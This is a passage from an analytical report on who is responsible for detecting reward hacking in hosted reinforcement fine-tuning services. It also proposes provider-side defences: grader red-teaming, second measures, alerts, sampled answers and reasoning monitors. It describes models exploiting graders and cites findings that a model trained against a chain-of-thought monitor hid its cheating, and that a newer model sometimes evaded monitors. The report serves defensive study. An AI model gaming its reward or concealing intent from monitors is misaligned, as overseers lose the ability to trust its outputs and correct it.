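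AWS puts the general duty on the customer too. Its universal terms, which apply to every service, require customers to make sure that their use of AI complies with the law and with AWS's Responsible AI Policy. Those terms don't mention graders, but customers should also read AWS's specific terms for machine-learning services. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that models from other companies may come with extra terms or a separate licence, so anyone training the open-weight models gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3 32B should check whether these apply.

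Two more of AWS's universal terms could matter after a failed job:

- Customers must comply with the technical documentation, including user guides. This probably refers to technical requirements, but AWS could point to it if a customer had ignored the advice to validate its reward function.
- Customers who publish a benchmark or evaluation of an AWS service must include everything needed to replicate it. A company that wanted to publish a case of reward hacking on Bedrock might therefore have to disclose its grader and test prompts, which could discourage it from publishing at all.

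Azure's terms are in Microsoft's Product Terms, and Google's are in its Service Specific Terms. Customers should check who must evaluate outputs, who may use the tuned model, and whether a preview or beta label removes the usual warranties. The label matters because Google offers RFT only through a beta interface, and OpenAI and AWS both provide their beta services "as is".

For comparison, the *Service Terms of Use* of Thinking Machines, an AI company that also hosts fine-tuning, state explicitly that the company accepts no responsibility or liability for the creation of fine-tuned models. This is no better for customers than a general clause about outputs, but it is easier to understand.

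### Shared-responsibility statements

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each publish a shared-responsibility model, which divides duties, mainly for security, between the cloud provider and its customers. In Amazon's version, AWS is responsible for protecting the infrastructure and customers are responsible for what they run on it. Google adds "shared fate", under which it also helps customers configure their systems securely. Microsoft has a separate version for AI, which distinguishes the AI platform, the application built on it and the way people use it.

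For an RFT job on Bedrock, AWS's shared responsibility model clearly covers the grader's Lambda function. AWS protects the servers that run it, and the customer writes the code and limits its permissions. But a grader can run securely and still give full marks to a wrong answer. The model assigns the code to the customer, which suggests that a flawed scoring rule is the customer's responsibility, but it includes no instruction for the customer to test the rule or for AWS to look for exploits.

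Microsoft's layers don't make clear who is responsible for a model judge, because the work spans more than one layer. Microsoft supplies and runs the judge, and the customer writes its prompt. If the judge prefers long answers, both have contributed to the flaw. The customer could have set a length limit, and Microsoft could have measured the preference across many tasks.

### The EU's rule on modified models

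Fine-tuning can also affect who legally counts as the model's provider. The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as writing technical documentation and having a copyright policy. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties. The main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

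Companies often don't publish that figure. If the customer can't know or estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations for most general-purpose models and a third of $10^{25}$ for those with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

A typical RFT job is far smaller. OpenAI's example job had 20 steps, and at step 10 it sampled about 510 training answers with 3,376 tokens each. At that rate, the whole job would process about 34 million tokens. As a rule of thumb, sampling a token takes about two operations for each parameter (a number in the model that training adjusts), and training on it takes about six. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token, the job would need

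$$34 \text{ million} \times 8 \times 100 \text{ billion} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

The lower of the two fixed thresholds is about 1,200 times as high, so even a job 100 times the size would stay below it. The typical RFT customer therefore does not become the provider of the general-purpose model, and the company that trained the original keeps the provider's duties. The Commission can revise its guidelines, so anyone planning an exceptionally large job should check the current version.

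A customer who stays under the threshold is still subject to the rest of the Act, which also covers AI systems, the products that companies build with models. AWS's Responsible AI Policy lists the Act among the laws customers must follow. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use and sets accuracy and human oversight requirements for high-risk systems. A company that sold a CV-screening tool like the one Jain and colleagues trained could therefore be responsible for its accuracy under the Act, however little computing power the fine-tuning used. If a flawed grader taught the tool to reject qualified candidates, the company would have to deal with that as the system's provider.

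## What a stronger division of responsibility would require

Customers now do nearly all the work of detecting when a model exploits its grader, although the provider runs the sampling, holds the reasoning text and could call a second model at any step. The provider could try to exploit the grader before training, require a second measure of quality, alert the customer when that measure and the grader's score diverge, send the customer a sample of high-scoring answers, monitor the reasoning text, and deliver a record of these checks with the model.

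Model developers and academic researchers already use most of these techniques on their own training runs and benchmarks. None of the works cited for these techniques recommends that companies selling RFT do the same for their customers, so the claim that these companies have a duty to do so is an inference.

### Attacking the grader before training

In an automatic attack, a language model receives the task and writes answers meant to score well without doing the task, and the provider runs each answer through the customer's grader. A careful customer can now do this by hand.

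Most of the evidence comes from graders for agents that work in a computer terminal. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) alternates three models. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to reject it, and a solver does the task without exploits to check that the new grader still accepts good work. The loop cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of tasks about fast graphics-card code, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench. KernelBench tasks all share one grader, so a single repair protects every task. RFT customers each write their own grader, so Terminal Bench is the better guide for them.

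In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) got better results on Terminal Bench by also moving the grader to a sandbox the agent can't touch. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that had repaired the graders, succeeded in 69.9% of its attacks before the repairs and 12.1% after. Its success rate on honest attempts fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, 63.1% of its attacks still worked.

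A model in an RFT job never sees the grader's code, which is a reason to expect the lower figure. But it gets thousands of scored attempts, and each update pushes it towards whatever scored well. Over a long job it may learn much of what it could have learned from reading the code, so its chances of finding an exploit probably lie between the two figures.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports attacks on the tests for 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of them and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%, so a weak attacker's failure to find exploits is poor evidence that the tests are sound. The attacks and the programs that checked them cost $14.36 in model calls.

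#### Making sure the bad answers are bad

An attacker can also pass the grader by accidentally doing the task. When Rajan hid the correct fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its successful "exploits" were that fix. Rajan caught these by comparing the changed lines with the correct fix, then ran the remaining code changes alongside the correct fix to check that they behaved differently. A provider can't use either check on an insurance letter or a medical summary, because good answers vary in wording and there is nothing to run.

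The provider can instead test a grader with damaged versions of good answers. Many RFT training files include reference answers, and the provider's software could change a figure, drop a "not" or delete the reason for a decision. The altered answer is nearly always wrong, so the provider doesn't have to judge what a good answer to the task would be. Rajan used a similar method on graders for scientific tasks and found weaknesses that the attacks had missed.

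For model judges, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests which kinds of damage to try. It sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly credited an answer:

- In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a requirement.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the answer said something related but different.

A weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as a strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. One standard set of damaged answers might therefore suit most customers' judges.

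#### Who repairs the grader

The provider should report exploits and leave the repair to the customer, because a repair changes what counts as a good answer. Automatic repairs also often go wrong. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the new tests that a model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct fix. A model judge reported that seven vulnerable tasks had been repaired, but only one had. In one comparison, Zeng and colleagues skipped the checks on honest work, and the success rate of honest attempts fell from 94.4% to 83.0%.

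After each repair, the provider can rerun the attack along with a set of known good answers, which needs to be varied. Zhong and colleagues checked their KernelBench repairs against a single reference solution, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the exploits.

Better graders can also produce better models. *RubricArmor*, which improves rubrics by attacking them, used its rubrics to train three small models with GRPO and outperformed the other rubric-writing methods in 13 of 15 comparisons.

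### A second measure and an alert

The second measure scores the same held-out answers as the training grader, but its scores never enter the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score Qwen's answers to a separate medical test. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A customer who saw only GPT-4o-mini's score would have paid for another 360 steps that made the model worse.

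Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive for scoring every training answer. For a hosted job, the second measure could be a judge like Sonnet, expert scores on a few dozen answers, or a program that checks the result. A judge also needs different instructions, because even a strong judge using the customer's rubric will miss what the rubric omits.

The two scores will rarely start level, so an alert should react to a change in the gap between them. Let $P_t$ be the training grader's mean score on the held-out prompts at step $t$, and $S_t$ the mean score on the second measure. The alert would watch

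$$D_t = (P_t - P_0) - (S_t - S_0)$$

If the training score rose faster than the second measure and the gap between them crossed a threshold, the provider would pause the job and keep the checkpoints from before the gap opened. Azure already pauses jobs based on cost, so it would need only a new trigger.

#### A signal only the provider can compute

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes another signal that a provider could use, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge. At each check, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts while it can see the rubric. The gap is the difference between how likely the model is to write those answers with the rubric and without it. It shrinks as the model learns the rubric, but in the runs with a weak judge, it stopped shrinking or grew again once real quality stopped improving.

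In four training runs, this signal closely followed the score from a panel of three strong judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never gave a reason to stop early. Calculating the signal requires a rubric written in words and the model's internal probabilities, which the hosted services' charts don't include. All four runs trained the same small model, so a provider should test the signal on its own models before relying on it.

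### Choosing which answers the customer reads

The provider has all the answers the model gives during training, which OpenAI and Azure customers can't read. It could send customers 30 of them by default at every review. If exploits are rare, reading a random sample would mostly waste time, and published audits suggest three better ways to choose which answers to send.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days during training, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. The auditors examined the three best sessions in each environment. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning a minimum reward. The customer's sample could similarly include the ten highest-scoring answers and ten from the largest group with the same score.

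The last ten could come from prompts that few answers passed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gave a strict checker a limited budget while training a model on programming problems. The checker suppressed hacking with half as many checks when it started with the groups that had the fewest passes. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits take hold on hard prompts.

That result also depended on the reward given to a caught exploit. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the only pass among eight answers is an exploit. Changing its reward to 0 makes all eight equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Changing it to −1 moves the exploit's advantage from +2.5 to −2.5, so training pushes the model away from the exploit. A customer who finds an exploit can write this penalty into the grader.

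The provider could also have a model do the first reading. Wang and Hao built an agent that compares answers and scores from different stages of training. It identified when the hacking began in all six test runs, with an average error of 20 steps. The researchers had planted a single bias in each run, and an unplanned exploit may be harder to recognise.

### Monitoring reasoning text

Only the provider can always read the model's reasoning, where an exploit may be easiest to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to monitor a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. But when the researchers made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward,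 the reasoning model learned to keep cheating while hiding its intention. A provider's monitor should therefore never affect the reward.

Reasoning has since become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that most of these findings come from tests where it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods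 beyond reading the reasoning.

None of the four services lists Astra for RFT, but customers may later train models with the same weakness. Reasoning monitors also miss stylistic exploits. In Wang and Hao's test, two monitors that judged the reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A flag from such a monitor is a good reason to look more closely at a job, but the absence of flags is weak evidence that the job is free of reward hacking.

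The customer can act on a flag without seeing the reasoning text. The provider could send the number of flags, the training step, and the final answers that followed from the flagged reasoning.

### A record delivered with the model

The tests are useful later only if the customer can see what they covered. Rajan argues that the rate of successful attacks depends on both the attacker and the tests, and should be reported with the attacker's name and results from repeated runs. The counting method also matters. Zhong and colleagues report 3,632 successful attacks on 323 of 1,968 tasks, while Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report the same number of attacks on 409 of 1,860 tasks.

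A record for an RFT job should therefore include the raw material:

- each version of the grader, with the attack answers and their scores
- the attacker's name and the number of attempts
- any known good answers that the grader rejected
- both measures at every check, and any alerts
- the person who responded to each alert, and what they changed

The customer should keep its own copy, as OpenAI's plan to close Evals shows.

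The table separates published practice from inference.

| Duty | Published practice | Inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the grader | Zhong and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues and Rajan | Damaged reference answers as a standard test; repairs by the customer | Model calls; $14.36 for 49 tasks in Rajan's audit |
| Second measure | *Rubric Dropout*, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Making it compulsory for customers | A stronger judge, on a small share of the answers |
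| Alert | Wang and Hao date the start of hacking from a known bias | The formula for $D_t$, the threshold and the pause | Delay after a false alarm |
| Sample of answers | *Avalon-M1*, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* | Sending 30 answers to the customer | About an hour of reading per review |
| Reasoning monitor | Baker and colleagues; OpenAI for its own models | Sending the customer the flags without the reasoning | Computing power |
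| Record | Rajan on naming the attacker | Delivering it with every tuned model | Storage and the customer's time |

### What stays with the customer

The customer has to write the grader, supply the good answers for testing it, choose the second measure, read the sample and decide on release, because only the customer knows what a good answer is. A provider's software can detect that two judges disagree about a letter to a claimant, but it can't determine which of them is right about the insurer's policy.

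Before release, a customer should have to show the person who approves the model:

- a short description of a good answer, written before training
- blind expert scores for the starting model and the trained one, on prompts that neither the training nor the monitoring used
- the record of grader tests, with a reason for accepting each exploit that remains
- notes from the reading of high-scoring answers, including what the reader checked them against
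- the name of the person responsible for stopping the model if its answers turn out to be wrong

The provider could check that these documents exist before it opens the model to live traffic, but it would struggle to judge their content because it doesn't know the task.

### Four objections

The strongest objection is that a provider may misjudge the customer's intent. A letter that leaves out a warning could be an exploit or the customer's house style. In Rajan's audit, a model judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases where running the code could settle whether a new test blocked an exploit, even after a filter had removed the tests that rejected the correct fix. But the provider can take on the duty to supply evidence and leave the judgement to the customer. For example, it can show the customer a reference answer that still scored 0.9 after the software damaged it, or two measures that have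 moved apart. This works well when the training file contains reference answers, but less well for creative writing, where the software has nothing to damage and the customer would have to sort through many doubtful cases.

The second objection is confidentiality, since a hospital may not want the provider to read prompts that contain patient records. But the provider's systems already process every answer, software can do the reading, and the sample goes only to the customer. OpenAI already monitors customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Confidentiality is still a problem if a second judge comes from another company, because that company would receive the customer's data. A Bedrock customer who relies on AWS's promise to keep its data inside AWS would need a judge that runs there. It is a harder problem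 when a provider wants to use what it learns from one customer to protect others. Zhong and colleagues let a repair found on one task protect others that use the same grading code, and a provider with thousands of customers could do this better than anyone, but OpenAI's terms probably allow it only with the customer's explicit agreement. Providers could still share general types of attack, such as answers that crash the grader, without sharing anyone's data.

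The third objection is that checks add cost and create false assurance. The cost is modest when a cheap model does the scoring. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge fees for 50 training steps on roughly 320 prompts. Some jobs may not need even that expense. Rajan cites an experiment on simple Python problems in which leaky tests changed the results on new problems by only 0.20 points. A provider could let customers skip the checks for an experimental model and require them only before live use.

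False assurance is harder to prevent. If 400 attacks all fail, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.7% at the 95% confidence level, and a different attacker might do much better. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes using an attacking model to probe the training environments until it could find no more exploits. The developers still audited answers throughout training, because the model being trained might discover others. They report that the share of confirmed hacking stayed below 2%, though this counts only what their checks could confirm. Reporting raw counts without a "pass" mark would help careful customers, but a manager in a hurry may still read "0 of 400" as "safe". The provider should therefore hold back live access until someone has also scored answers by hand.

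Finally, a provider that tests graders may **take on liability** for the exploits it misses. It could promise only to run named tests and report the results, as a laboratory does. Under a warranty like OpenAI's, a customer could complain if a documented attack never ran, but probably not if it ran and missed something. This protection is weaker once a monitor has flagged an exploit, because a provider that didn't tell the customer would be in a worse position than one that had never looked. Sending customers every flag automatically would reduce that risk but not remove it, so a cautious legal department may still prefer not to look. Providers are therefore more likely to sell such checks as an option than to include them in every job, unless customers or regulators demand them.

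### One job from start to finish

The following job and its numbers are invented for illustration. An insurer trains a model to tell claimants whether their policy covers a claim and why. A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. The insurer has 400 prompts for training, 100 for monitoring and 60 for a final test by its claims experts. Each step samples 160 answers and costs $20, and the insurer plans 100 steps.

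| When | Check | Result | Who acts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | First attack | 36 of 400 bad answers score 0.8 or more | Insurer deducts points for policy exclusions that don't apply | All 400 answers, their scores, the attacker's name and grader version 1 |
| Before training | Second attack | 4 of 400 pass, but the grader rejects 6 of 40 known good answers | Insurer loosens the new rule | Version 2 and the six rejected answers |
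| Before training | Third attack | 5 of 400 pass, and the grader rejects 1 of 40 good answers | Insurer approves the grader | Version 3, the approver's name and the reason |
| Step 50 | Reasoning monitor | 4 of 200 texts discuss what a scorer would like | Provider sends the four final answers, and the job continues | Number of flags and the step |
| Step 60 | Alert | $D_t$ above 0.10 twice in a row | Provider pauses the job, and insurer reads 30 answers | Both scores, the answers and what the reader found |
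| After the pause | Restart from step 40 | Version 4 of the grader | Provider rescores stored answers to set a new baseline | Version 4 and the new baseline |
| Step 100 | Second measure | $D_t$ is 0.04 | Nobody needs to act | Final scores |
| Before release | Blind expert scores | 0.48 for the starting model, 0.66 for the trained one | Insurer's release manager decides | Expert scores, open problems and the decision |

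In the first attack, 28 of the 36 successful answers listed every exclusion in the policy, so one always fitted. The insurer's first repair was too strict, because some claims involve two exclusions. Retesting the good answers revealed this before training could push the model away from them.

The alert fired during the job because the two scores separated:

| Step | Training grader | Second measure | $D_t$ |
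|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The threshold of 0.10 allows for noise. If the two measures differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 per answer, the standard error of $D_t$ with 100 answers is about 0.04. A healthy job would then cross the threshold in about 1% of checks, and the chance of at least one crossing in ten checks would be at most about 9%. Requiring two crossings in a row makes false alarms rarer, but here it delayed the insurer's alarm by ten steps.

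When the insurer's staff read the sample, they found that 19 of the 30 answers falsely told the claimant that a specialist had reviewed the claim. The attack hadn't tested this sentence, and the judge scored answers containing it highly. The insurer changed the grader to give 0 to any answer that claimed a review, and restarted training from step 40. The 20 discarded steps had cost $400. Without the alert, the insurer would have spent another $800 on the remaining 40 steps while the false sentence spread to more answers.

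At the end, the training grader's scores had risen by 0.26, and the experts confirmed 0.18 of that gain. The experts also found that four of the 60 answers gave an old deadline for appeals. The policy text the insurer supplied with its prompts was out of date, and both judges had checked the answers against it. No provider could have caught this error. The insurer corrected the text, the experts scored new answers to those questions, and the release manager approved the model.

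The provider's checks cost $112, about 5% of the $2,400 training bill:

- $36 for 1,200 attack answers at 3 cents each
- $52 for the second judge, which scored 100 answers at each of 13 checks, at 4 cents each
- $24 for the reasoning monitor, which read 200 texts at each of 12 checks, at 1 cent each

Using the stronger judge on all 19,200 training answers would have cost $768. The insurer's staff spent an hour reading the sample, and its experts spent six hours on the blind scoring. At $80 an hour, those seven hours cost $560, five times as much as the automatic checks.
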